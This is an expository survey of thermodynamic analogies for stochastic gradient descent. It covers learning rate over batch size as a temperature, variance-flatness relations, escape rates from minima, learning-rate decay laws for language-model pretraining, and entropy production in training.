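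## Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

Yaida's relations describe SGD once it has reached a steady state, without assigning it a temperature. Many researchers use the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, as a temperature, because the weights fluctuate more with a higher learning rate and less with a larger batch. In physics, temperature also determines how fluctuations divide among directions and how often a system escapes from a minimum. SGD differs from a physical system at a fixed temperature in both respects.

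### From a step of SGD to a temperature

Suppose the gradients of individual examples have covariance matrix C, and SGD draws the B examples of each mini-batch independently. The gradient noise ξ then has covariance C/B, and one step is

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηξ.

Now treat each step as a short time dt = η. The first change becomes −∇L dt. The second has typical size η√(C/B), which is √(ηC/B) times √dt. The steps therefore approximate the stochastic differential equation

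dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηC/B) dW,

where dW is Gaussian noise of variance dt, independent from one moment to the next. The learning rate and the batch size now appear only as η/B.

Langevin motion at temperature T follows the same equation with √(2T) as the noise factor. Its stationary distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, proportional to exp(−L/T), which this literature usually calls the Gibbs distribution. If C is σ² times the identity matrix, the two equations match when

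T = ησ²/(2B).

With η = 0.1, B = 100 and σ² = 1, T is 0.0005. A posterior with a flat prior has the same form when nβ = 1/T = 2,000. With 50,000 training examples, β is 0.04, so the distribution is far hotter than the untempered posterior, which has β = 1. The noise variance σ² depends on the data and the network, so two networks with the same η/B can have different temperatures.

The match requires steps small enough for continuous time to be a good approximation, and noise that is equally strong in all directions and at all values of the weights. The differential equation also assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next, which is not true in ordinary training.

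Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, obtain the continuous-time equation by taking η and B to zero together with their ratio fixed. A batch must contain at least one example, so Yaida's objection to the continuous-time limit still applies. The equation can still be accurate for linear networks. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, found that it agrees closely with discrete SGD even at fairly large learning rates.

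The idea developed in the late 2010s. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei modelled SGD near a minimum with this equation and a quadratic loss. Smith and Le connected the temperature to the sharpness of the minima that SGD reaches in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the Gibbs distribution for isotropic noise and studied noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Chaudhari and Soatto soon objected that real gradient noise is too uneven for SGD to be in equilibrium.

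### Trading learning rate against batch size

If only η/B matters, multiplying the batch size by ten has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ten. Practitioners call scaling η and B by the same factor the linear scaling rule. It can speed up training on parallel hardware, because with η and B both ten times as large, SGD covers the same training time t in a tenth of the steps while processing the same number of examples.

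The rule comes from an equation that assumes small steps, so it should fail once a large batch requires a large learning rate. For example, suppose the gradient noise of a single example has variance 1 in the one-dimensional bowl of the previous section. At B = 100 and η = 0.1, the mean excess loss is 0.00026. At B = 1,000 and η = 1, η/B is the same but the excess loss is 0.0005, nearly twice as high. At B = 2,000 and η = 2, the weights never settle. The sharpest direction of the loss limits the learning rate, and once η reaches that limit, increasing the batch size can only lower the temperature.

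Adam changes the rule because it divides each update by a gradient size that depends on the batch size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about σ/√B, so Adam in effect multiplies the learning rate by √B/σ. Putting this into the formula for T gives ησ/(2√B). To keep the temperature constant, the learning rate should then grow with the square root of the batch size, so it should double when the batch size quadruples. This square-root rule fails when the batch is so large that noise no longer dominates.

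### A phase diagram and a free energy

Park and colleagues mapped how a small network behaves as η/B changes. The network had three inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units with a bounded activation function (tanh), and one output. It was trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same shape. The researchers copied the first and last weight matrices from the teacher and trained only the middle one. They varied the learning rate from 1/8 to 256 at a batch size of 4, so η/B ranged from 1/32 to 64, and separately varied the spread of the initial weights. At each setting they trained 100 networks for 100,000 steps.

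The final test loss ranged from about 0.1 down to 10⁻⁷, and the settings fell into three regions, which Park and colleagues named after phases of magnetic materials. In the ferromagnetic phase, with low η/B and small initial weights, the networks learned the task. In the jammed phase, with large initial weights, the units started out saturated, where their gradients nearly vanish, and training made little progress. In the paramagnetic phase, with high η/B, fluctuations prevented convergence regardless of the initial weights. For the smallest initial weights, the loss rose steeply near η/B = 1. Park and colleagues recommend choosing the highest temperature in the ferromagnetic phase, so that training is fast but still converges.

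This is a useful map of where training works, but it doesn't show that η/B is the right coordinate, because the batch size was 4 throughout and only the learning rate varied. The transition near η/B = 1 is therefore a transition near η = 4. It could partly be the ordinary instability of overly large steps, which occurs even without noise at a learning rate set by the curvature. Repeating the sweep at other batch sizes would separate this instability from an effect of η/B. The formula for the phase boundary also uses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the end of training, so it can't be used to predict the boundary before training.

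Another approach measures the temperature instead of assuming a formula for it. Among all distributions over the weights, the Gibbs distribution at temperature T has the lowest free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the average loss and S is the entropy. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (*SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, 2025) tested whether the stationary states of SGD minimize F for some T that rises with the learning rate. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 28 learning rates for 1.6 million steps each, with the weight vector held at length 1 and a batch size of 128. They estimated the entropy from distances between weight vectors, as in the ideal-gas study.

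For each learning rate, the paper sets T to the slope dU/dS, the extra loss per unit of extra entropy as the learning rate rises. If the curve of loss against entropy is convex, this choice guarantees that F has its minimum at the right learning rate, so the experiments test whether the curve is convex. It was convex for a narrow network that could not fit all its training data, at learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.01. ResNet-18 and the larger image set CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern. This regularity is real but much weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because the comparison covers only the distributions that SGD reached at other learning rates, whereas the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of all possible distributions.

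The measured temperature was also not simply proportional to η. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted power laws to it, and in a network eight times as wide the temperature fell towards zero at small learning rates as training went on. This is probably because a network able to fit every example has no gradient noise at a perfect fit, where each example's gradient is zero. SGD can then settle exactly into the minimum, whereas noise with a constant σ², as in T = ησ²/(2B), would keep it moving. The wide network did not quite match this case. As training went on, its mini-batch gradients shrank roughly as the 0.78 power of the full gradient, rather than the power of 1 that a perfect fit requires. With smaller training sets the power approached 1.

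### Less wandering in flatter directions

The Gibbs distribution predicts that, near a minimum, the variance of the weights along a direction of curvature κ is T/κ. The weights should therefore fluctuate more along flatter directions.

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found the opposite, with the weights varying less in directions where the loss was flatter. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST and recorded the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs (passes through the data) late in training. They split this motion into independent directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads most. The first was a steady drift, which they set aside. For each of the others, they measured flatness as the width of the region where the loss stayed below e ≈ 2.72 times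 its minimum. The variance of the weights along a direction was roughly proportional to flatness⁻⁴, at several learning rates and batch sizes.

Since this width is proportional to 1/√κ, equilibrium predicts a variance proportional to flatness². Along a direction twice as flat, the variance should have been four times as large, but it was about one sixteenth as large. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) also uses principal components and reports an inverse relation between variance and flatness for dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units.

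Anisotropic noise is the most obvious possible cause. In a bowl, the variance of the weights along a direction with curvature κ is ηc/(2κ) for small steps, where c is the variance of the mini-batch noise in that direction. Many measurements find that the noise covariance is close to proportional to the Hessian, so c ≈ aκ for some constant a. Flatter directions then have both a weaker restoring force and less noise, so the curvature cancels and the variance is about ηa/2 in every direction.

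This removes the expected trend without reversing it. A variance proportional to flatness⁻⁴, or κ², would require the noise to grow as κ³, far faster than anyone has measured. So at least one other assumption must be wrong, or the measurement must be misleading.

### Shuffled data, short windows and coupled layers

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, traced much of the reversal to the usual practice of shuffling the examples and using each exactly once per epoch. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the mini-batch gradients must average to the full gradient, so the noise sums to zero over the epoch. Noise in one direction early in the epoch therefore makes noise in the opposite direction slightly more likely later.

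With M batches per epoch, the correlation between the gradient noise at two steps of the same epoch is −1/(M − 1), or about −0.001 for M = 1,000. Over a full epoch, these small correlations add up to cancel the noise completely. In steep directions, the cancellation has little effect because the loss pulls the weights back long before the epoch ends. In flat directions, it keeps the weights from wandering for many epochs. For SGD without momentum, the variance of the weights in flat directions is then η²cM/6, which doesn't depend directly on the restoring force. If c is proportional to κ, so is the variance.

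The two regimes meet at a curvature of 3(1 − μ)/(ηM), where μ is the momentum coefficient and M is the number of training examples divided by B. This curvature is therefore inversely proportional to η/B. The table below compares the predictions with the measurement.

| Noise in the mini-batch gradient | Variance against curvature κ | Variance against flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 1/κ | flatness² |
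| Proportional to the Hessian | constant | constant |
| Proportional to the Hessian, shuffled data, flat directions | κ | flatness⁻² |
| Measured by Feng and Tu | about κ² | about flatness⁻⁴ |

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with a momentum of 0.9 and 1,000 batches per epoch. After training, they followed the weights for another 20 epochs along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature, subtracting a slow drift. The predicted crossover was at a curvature κ of about 0.43, and only 35 directions lay above it. Below it, the variance grew as κ to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. In a larger network, ResNet-20, the power was 0.82 ± 0.10.

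They also ran a control in which SGD drew every mini-batch afresh from the whole training set. The negative correlations disappeared, and the variance stayed constant over a much wider range of curvatures. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the sampling and the variance changed as the theory predicts. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, because 20 epochs were too short for the weights to spread fully.

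Shuffling alone gives an exponent of 1 in κ, half of what Feng and Tu found. Part of the difference probably comes from applying principal component analysis to a short stretch of training, since the components follow whichever directions that run happened to spread in. Kühn and Rosenow simulated 12,000 steps in a 2,500-dimensional bowl with the same curvature and noise in all directions. The variances along the principal components were very unequal, even though the true variances were equal. In the first layer of LeNet, the exponent was 1.02 along the eigenvectors of the Hessian but 1.54 along the principal components of the same weights.

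Feng and Tu's own theory also suggests that the short window may matter. They treat each mini-batch as a separate random landscape and assume that the weights move too slowly for the restoring force to matter. The variance then depends only on the strength of the noise in each direction, and scales as flatness⁻². They measured a power of −4 and attribute the difference to approximations in the theory.

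Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, approached the puzzle by replacing the loss with a different energy function. For any linear process with random kicks, one can construct an energy function for which the Boltzmann distribution holds, and it generally differs from the loss. Flatter directions of this function do have more variance, but the construction defines its curvature as the inverse of the measured variance, up to a constant, so this relation holds automatically.

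They also used the equation for such a process to infer the curvature of the loss from the measured noise and variance. The inferred curvature was higher in directions with less variance, which is the ordinary relation, not the inverse one. This doesn't refute Feng and Tu, who measured the loss directly. The inference assumes uncorrelated noise and a settled distribution. If shuffling or a short window has reduced the variance in flat directions, the inferred curvature in those directions will be too high.

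Gross and colleagues showed that an inverse relation between fluctuations and flatness can arise without shuffling. They studied linear networks on synthetic Gaussian data, mostly drawing mini-batches with replacement. In a single-layer network, the fluctuations differed across the directions they examined, but the loss was effectively equally flat in all of them. In a two-layer network, the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in the other, and this coupling produced larger fluctuations where the loss was less flat. The coupling is a second possible mechanism for the inverse relation, but how much it contributes in nonlinear networks is unknown.

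The exponent −4 therefore looks specific to one method of analysis, but the failure of the equilibrium prediction is robust. This failure matters to anyone who uses the weights along an SGD run as a substitute for posterior samples, because the posterior spreads most in flat directions, where SGD on shuffled data spreads least. Covariances measured along the run would give too little weight to flat directions, which also affect accuracy. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of LeNet's weights lying along the 35 sharpest directions, test accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. It reached 10%, the level of guessing, after they had removed about 7,000 directions, nearly all far flatter than those 35.

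### Escape from a minimum

Temperature also governs how long a physical system stays in a local minimum. The system must cross an energy barrier of height ΔE to leave, and it does so at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔE/T), the Arrhenius law of chemistry. Under this law, the escape rate of SGD with constant, isotropic noise depends on the difference Lₛ − L*, where L* is the loss at the minimum and Lₛ is the loss at the lowest pass out of it.

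Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, dropped the assumption of constant noise. Under a squared-error loss, the gradient of each example is its error times the gradient of the network's output. The noise covariance therefore contains the squared errors, and if their size is unrelated to the output gradients, it is approximately

(2L(w)/B) H,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise is shaped like the Hessian, as before, but its strength is also proportional to the loss. SGD becomes noisier as it climbs.

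They then measured time with a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On this clock the noise has constant strength, and the weights move down the slope of log L instead of L. The barrier becomes log Lₛ − log L*, and an exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the escape rate is proportional to

(Lₛ/L*)^−(B/(ηκ) + 1 − n/2),

where κ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. The ratio η/B still appears, but the ratio of the losses has replaced their difference.

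Suppose B/(ηκ) = 10 and n = 2, so the exponent is −10. A barrier whose top has twice the loss of the minimum then reduces the escape rate by a factor of about 1,000, whether the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 1 to 2. Under the Arrhenius law, a temperature that gave the same factor for the first barrier would give a factor of 10³⁰⁰ for the second. Doubling the curvature halves the exponent and reduces the suppression factor to 32, so SGD leaves sharp minima more easily. At a minimum with zero loss, the noise vanishes and SGD never leaves, whereas the Arrhenius law still gives a positive escape rate.

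In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Mori and colleagues found that the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early in training. The theory also predicts that the weights in one-dimensional linear regression follow a power-law distribution, L^−(1 + B/(ηκ)), with much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The measured exponents agreed well with this prediction across a range of batch sizes at three learning rates, with a slight deviation at η = 1. Because this experiment varied both the learning rate and the batch size, it tests the ratio η/B more directly than the phase diagram or the free-energy study.

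The evidence from a neural network is weaker. Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to separate odd from even digits, then changed the learning rate and timed how long the loss took to exceed various multiples of its starting value. This shows how far SGD climbs, but not whether it crossed into another minimum. The times followed power laws. To match the exponents, they took κ = 95.6 from the largest Hessian eigenvalue and chose n = 9, having estimated about 10 from the eigenvalues. The same n worked at several learning rates, so the fit has some predictive power.

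The formula also implies that a minimum becomes unstable when n exceeds 2(B/(ηκ) + 1). For this network at a batch size of 10, that happens at a learning rate of about 0.03. But even noiseless gradient descent is unstable at a minimum with curvature 95.6 once η exceeds 2/95.6, or about 0.021. The continuous-time theory therefore predicts instability only at learning rates where its assumption of small steps has already failed.

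*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) simulates how several methods escape a minimum of a two-dimensional loss, over 100 runs of 500 steps. Noise that grew with the loss could reproduce SGD's success rate, while Langevin motion with constant noise could not, which supports the central role of changing noise. All the methods escaped more slowly when the minimum was flatter.

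Curvature alone is a poor guide to generalization, which makes a preference for flat minima less important. Huang and Deng point out that in networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes.

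## Learning-rate decay in language-model pretraining

Developers of language models lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss then falls much faster than it did just before. If the learning rate acts as a temperature, lowering it is cooling. The analogy raises the practical questions of how far the loss will fall and how best to lower the rate. Researchers have tested answers on language models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

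The drop in loss from learning-rate decay is clearest under the warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rises from zero over the first few hundred or few thousand steps, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in the last 10% to 20%. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the large language models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 among those trained this way. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually from the end of warmup. During the long constant phase, the loss falls more slowly than in a cosine run, but it drops sharply once the decay begins and often ends lower.

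### A valley with a sloping floor

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains the sharp drop in loss during learning-rate decay by comparing the loss surface to a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, gradient noise bounces the weights between the walls, which keeps the loss high, but the weights also travel quickly along the valley. Lowering the rate lets them settle near the floor, so the loss falls to reflect the progress they had already made.

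Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, turned this picture into a model with two variables:

ℓ(x, y) = f(y) + ½κ(y)x².

Here y is the position along the valley, f(y) is the height of the floor, x is the distance from the middle of the valley, and κ(y) is the curvature of the walls. Because x changes much faster than y, we can hold y fixed and treat x as a weight in the one-dimensional bowl from the earlier sections. If the gradient noise has standard deviation σ, the variance of x for small steps is ησ²/(2κ), so the average excess loss is ησ²/4.

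The curvature cancels, because steeper walls confine the weights more tightly but also raise the loss more for a given displacement. Liu and colleagues match this result to the equipartition theorem of classical physics. In thermal equilibrium, every vibrating part of a system has the same average potential energy, ½k_BT, however stiff its spring. The learning rate then corresponds to temperature, and the slope of excess loss against learning rate corresponds to heat capacity.

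Equipartition fails if the noise is stronger in steeper directions, as it is in the image classifiers of the previous section. Each direction's excess loss is still proportional to η, so the total is too. A linear relationship between loss and learning rate is therefore evidence for a roughly quadratic loss and small steps, but not for equipartition.

### Cooling GPT-2

Liu and colleagues looked for this line in GPT-2-small, which they trained with Adam on OpenWebText for 10,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over 2,000 steps, stayed there for 7,000, and fell to a final value η_min over the last 1,000. They varied only η_min. Over the upper part of the range, the final validation loss followed

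loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min.

By this formula, the loss is about 0.066 higher if the learning rate stays at 0.0006 than if it decays to zero. In practice, the loss was lowest near η_min = 5×10⁻⁵ and rose again below that. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the weights falling out of equilibrium. The learning rate also sets the size of the steps, so if it falls too quickly, the weights almost stop moving before they have settled.

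They also used the slope to estimate the number of steep directions, replacing Adam with sign descent, which moves each weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. The excess loss per steep direction is then √(π/32)ση, or about 0.31ση. With σ estimated at 7×10⁻⁵, a slope of 110 corresponds to about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the model's 124 million parameters.

Sign descent is Adam without its running averages, and using it in place of Adam is probably not the weakest step in the estimate. If we keep the averages and noise dominates the gradient, Adam behaves like SGD with learning rate η/σ. The excess loss per direction is then 0.25ση, which raises the estimate only to 6.3 million.

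Two other assumptions matter more. The calculation uses the same noise level for every weight, and it assumes that the steep directions line up with individual weights, because sign descent adjusts each weight separately. If the noise varies, 5 million is only an effective count. The count also depends on the length of the decay. Directions too flat to respond within 1,000 steps contribute little to the slope, so a longer decay should give a higher count. Liu and colleagues did not compare their estimate with the network's measured curvatures.

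### The fastest way to cool

The valley model also gives an optimal decay schedule. Let V_t be the variance of x after t steps of decay. A step at learning rate η_t changes it to

V_{t+1} = (1 − η_tκ)²V_t + η_t²σ².

As a function of η_t, this is a parabola with its minimum at η_t = κV_t/(κ²V_t + σ²). Substituting that value gives

1/V_{t+1} = 1/V_t + κ²/σ²,

so 1/V grows by the same amount at every step. If the weights start in equilibrium at learning rate η, then for small steps

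η_t = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), where t_h = 2/(κη).

Minimizing the variance one step at a time also minimizes it at the end, because a smaller variance now never leads to a larger one later.

The schedule begins by suddenly halving the learning rate, because this minimizes the variance after the first step. That variance is a quadratic function of the rate used for the step. A rate of η leaves the variance unchanged because the weights are already in equilibrium at that rate, and a rate of zero leaves it unchanged because the weights don't move. The parabola therefore has equal heights at 0 and η, so its minimum is midway between them, at η/2.

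After this jump, the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t_h). At every step it is twice the equilibrium value for the current learning rate, so the weights never reach equilibrium under the best decay schedule. Sign descent gives the same formula with a different t_h. Decaying step sizes go back to Robbins and Monro's work of 1951, long before the thermodynamic analogy.

Liu and colleagues tested the schedule in a simulated bowl with 10,000 equally steep directions, a curvature of 2 and a starting rate of 0.1, which gives t_h = 10. They tried many combinations of initial drop and decay time. As predicted, an initial drop to one half and a decay time of 10 gave the lowest final loss. This checks the algebra under the assumptions used to derive it, but they did not train a language model with the schedule. In a second simulation, with curvatures from 0.01 to 100, the flatter directions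 kept more excess loss. This happened because t_h is inversely proportional to κ, so no single t_h can suit a network with such a wide range of curvatures.

Experiments on GPT-2 tested a related prediction. Under the optimal schedule, decaying the learning rate to η_min takes fewer than 1/(κη_min) steps, however high the rate was before. Raising the constant rate used before the decay should therefore speed up progress along the valley floor without requiring a much longer decay. Higher constant rates gave lower final losses, until training failed numerically at a rate of 0.0015.

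### Predicting the whole loss curve

Other researchers worked from measured loss curves. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed the formula

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂.

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ adds up the effects of earlier reductions in the learning rate. A reduction of Δη lowers the loss by CΔη(1 − λ^m)/(1 − λ) after m steps, an effect that grows and then levels off exponentially, over roughly 1,000 steps when λ = 0.999. In the main fit, C was 0.411, so lowering the rate from 0.0002 to zero would eventually reduce the loss by about 0.08.

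The build-up is gradual because the measured loss responds to learning-rate changes with a delay. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had started to rise. Changing how Adam averages squared gradients did not affect the delay, and they did not find its cause. The valley model offers a possible cause: under SGD, the excess loss in a direction of curvature κ takes about 1/(2ηκ) steps to adjust to a new learning rate.

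Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, studied single reductions. They trained models for 8,000 steps at one rate, switched abruptly to a lower one, and compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run with the same sum of learning rates. In one example, the extra fall in loss grew to about 0.09. An exponential curve levelled off too early to match it, while a power law fitted well. In their formula, each reduction Δη lowers the loss by

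BΔη[1 − (1 + Cη^(−γ)S)^(−β)],

where η is the rate after the reduction and S is the sum of learning rates since then.

A single direction in the valley model relaxes exponentially, but many directions together can produce a power law. Li, Chen and colleagues derived one for kernel regression, a linear model on fixed features with a quadratic loss. They measured time s by the sum of learning rates. The effect of noise in a direction of curvature κ then fades as exp(−2κs), and the total effect fades as

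K(s) = Σ κ_j² exp(−2κ_j s).

One factor of κ_j appears because steeper directions count more in the loss, and the other because they receive more noise. If the curvatures fall off as j^(−q), K falls off as s^(−(2 − 1/q)). The noise decays exponentially in each direction, faster in steeper ones, and the sum of these exponentials is a power law. Rearranging the resulting loss formula gives nearly the law of Luo and colleagues. This quadratic model also reproduces the advantage of a long constant phase, even though the noise differs between directions and equipartition therefore doesn't hold.

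### A response function for learning-rate drops

A response function describes how the effect of a perturbation develops over time, and it lets us add up the effects of many perturbations. Tissue and colleagues' formula has exactly this form for reductions in the learning rate. In Luo and colleagues' formula, the effects also add up, but how each one develops depends on the later learning rates. When Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate abruptly, the size of the effect was roughly proportional to the reduction, except at high starting rates. The linear regime therefore extends to surprisingly large changes, including tenfold reductions.

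These response functions were fitted to earlier learning-rate reductions, whereas a fluctuation-dissipation theorem would predict the response from fluctuations at a constant rate. The quadratic theory of Luo and colleagues suggests a way to do this. Under SGD, B equals one quarter of the total variance of the gradient noise, which one could measure before lowering the rate. Luo and colleagues fitted B instead, and they trained with AdamW, for which the formula would be different. Predicting the drop in loss from measured noise would be a much stronger test of the physics than fitting the loss curve.

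As forecasting tools, the laws work well.

| Law | Parameters | Runs used for fitting | Runs predicted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and colleagues | 594 million | Constant and cosine, 20,000 steps | New schedules, 60,000 steps | About 0.2% of the loss |
| Luo and colleagues | 25 to 400 million | Constant, cosine and one abrupt switch, up to 24,000 steps | New schedules, and runs of up to 72,000 steps | 0.004 to 0.005 |
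| Li, Chen and colleagues | 400 million and 1 billion | One schedule with two abrupt reductions, 20 billion tokens | Cosine and warmup-stable-decay, 20 billion tokens | Curves agree closely |

An error of 0.2%, or about 0.005 at these losses, is small enough to distinguish schedules whose final losses differ by 0.02, but too large to rank schedules with nearly equal losses. Luo and colleagues also fitted the formula of Tissue and colleagues to their own runs. Its average error was higher than that of their own formula at all three model sizes, for example 0.0071 against 0.0053 at 400 million parameters. For comparison, the final losses of runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.001.

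Luo and colleagues also predicted long runs of a somewhat larger model, with 1 billion parameters, and Tissue and colleagues did the same for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Tissue and colleagues also fitted the published loss curve of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, but a fit to a finished run is much weaker evidence than a prediction. Accuracy fell at higher learning rates. In the 25-million-parameter model of Luo and colleagues, the share of variance explained dropped from 0.9975 at a peak rate of 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on low-budget pretraining, still uses the formula, applying it to both the optimizer's learning rate and an effective learning rate for one group of weights.

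### Schedules derived from the laws

A law that predicts the final loss can also guide the search for a better schedule. This is a harder test of the law, because the search favors schedules for which the predicted loss is too low. In the formula of Tissue and colleagues, the predicted loss keeps falling after the learning rate reaches zero, even though the weights no longer move. They acknowledge the problem, and Luo and colleagues proved that minimizing the formula's predicted loss leads to a degenerate schedule.

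The formula of Luo and colleagues predicts the lowest loss for a schedule with a long constant phase followed by a decay close to (1 − τ)^1.5, where τ is the completed fraction of the decay phase. They had not fitted the formula to any warmup-stable-decay run. In training, the schedule's final loss was more than 0.02 lower than that of a cosine schedule, and at 400 million parameters it also beat warmup-stable-decay schedules with a tuned decay length. Li, Chen and colleagues obtained a similar schedule from their own law, and it beat the standard schedules on a 1-billion-parameter model.

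None of these schedules begins with the halving that Liu and colleagues derived. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved for the best schedule in kernel regression, where curvatures vary widely. For hard tasks, this schedule keeps the rate at the highest stable value for most of the run and then lowers it smoothly, approximately as (1 − τ)^(2q − 1). The long period at a high rate helps flat directions, and the noise in steep directions can be removed near the end. For easy tasks, the decay starts at once. The sudden halving therefore results from giving every direction the same curvature. Li, Wang and colleagues also proved that performance improves more slowly with training length when the decay profile is fixed in absolute steps than when it stretches with the run, even if the experimenter retunes the profile's height.

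They take their result to support the decay power of 1.5, which corresponds to q = 1.25. The agreement is only rough. In their theory, q = 1.25 also implies that the effect of a learning-rate reduction levels off with an exponent β of 0.2, but Luo and colleagues used β = 0.4 for their abrupt switches, which would correspond to a decay power of about 2.3. The exact shape may matter little, because any final decay of the form (1 − τ)^p with p > q − 1 achieves the best possible rate of improvement.

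Researchers also disagree about the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues consider decay to zero suboptimal because their 1/t schedule would need infinitely many steps to reach it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that a linear decay to zero consistently beat other schedules when they tuned the peak rate and used compute-optimal amounts of data. A 610-million-parameter model trained with this schedule on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a decay to one tenth of the peak. The short decay in the GPT-2 experiment probably explains much of the difference between the findings, since a 1,000-step cosine decay gives the weights far less time to settle than a linear decay over a whole run.

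Decaying the learning rate to zero also makes training runs more alike. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares models of different sizes under schedules with the same shape relative to the length of the run. When each loss curve was divided by its final loss, the curves differed during the decay by less than the run-to-run noise.

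### What the thermodynamic terms add

Many of the terms Liu and colleagues use are new names for parts of the quadratic model. "Heat capacity" is the slope of the excess loss against the learning rate. Their first law splits the loss into the height of the floor and the excess from the walls, though they note that this split does not determine either part. Their second law is that after a learning-rate reduction, the excess loss cannot fall below its equilibrium value at the new rate. This follows directly from the equation for the variance.

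Two of the terms imply predictions that experiments could contradict. Equipartition requires equal excess loss in every steep direction, but the GPT-2 experiment measured only the total. Equipartition fails if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature κ, because the excess loss in each direction is then proportional to κ under SGD and to √κ under sign descent. The paper's version of Fourier's law of heat conduction predicts that the loss relaxes exponentially after a sudden reduction in the learning rate. The loss does so along a single direction, but Luo and colleagues measured a power law for the whole network.

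The idea of falling out of equilibrium is more useful because it explains why a short decay to a very low learning rate can do worse than a milder decay. A quadratic model gives the same result without the physics. To account for the successful loss laws, such a model needs a wide range of curvatures, and even then the quadratic theory of Luo and colleagues does not produce the factor η^(−γ) in their formula. They suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the curvature around the weights.

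Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, took a more specific prediction from thermodynamics, the Mpemba effect, in which a hotter system cools faster than a colder one in the same bath. They showed that, for some valley-shaped losses, a particular constant learning rate before the decay eliminates the slowest part of the relaxation, so the loss falls faster during the decay. The GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues show no such optimum, since the final loss kept improving with higher constant rates until training failed.

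## Entropic forces and irreversibility in training

The cooling analogy assumes that training stays close to equilibrium. For systems that don't, physicists use stochastic thermodynamics, whose central quantity is entropy production. Entropy production measures how easily an observer could tell whether a recording of a process is playing forwards or backwards. Researchers have used it to derive upper bounds on how much a network can learn, and to explain why SGD tends to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss.

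### Paths and their reverses

A walker on a ring of three sites steps clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3. Its stationary distribution is uniform, but a clockwise lap from a given site has probability 8/27, and the reverse lap only 1/27. Entropy production is the average logarithm of the ratio of a path's probability to that of its reverse, here (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23, per step. In thermal equilibrium every path is as likely as its reverse, so the entropy production is zero.

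Fluctuation theorems extend this comparison to systems that someone is actively changing. Suppose the weights start in a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T, and we then change the energy function, for example by altering the data behind a posterior. The work W is the total energy change from these alterations, each evaluated at the weights of that moment. Crooks's theorem compares the work with that of the same alterations made in reverse order:

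P_forward(W) / P_reverse(−W) = exp((W − ΔF)/T),

where ΔF is the change in free energy. Averaging over W gives Jarzynski's equality, ⟨exp(−W/T)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/T). On average the work is at least ΔF, and the excess divided by T is the entropy produced.

The single spin from the first section, which is up 80% of the time, provides a check at T = 1. Suddenly switching on a field of 1 changes the energy by −1 if the spin is up and by +1 if it is down, so the average work is −0.6. Jarzynski's equality gives ΔF = −ln(0.8e + 0.2/e) = −0.81. The average work exceeds ΔF by 0.21, and at T = 1 this excess work equals the entropy produced. For a weak field, the excess work is half the variance of the work divided by T, which again links response to fluctuation.

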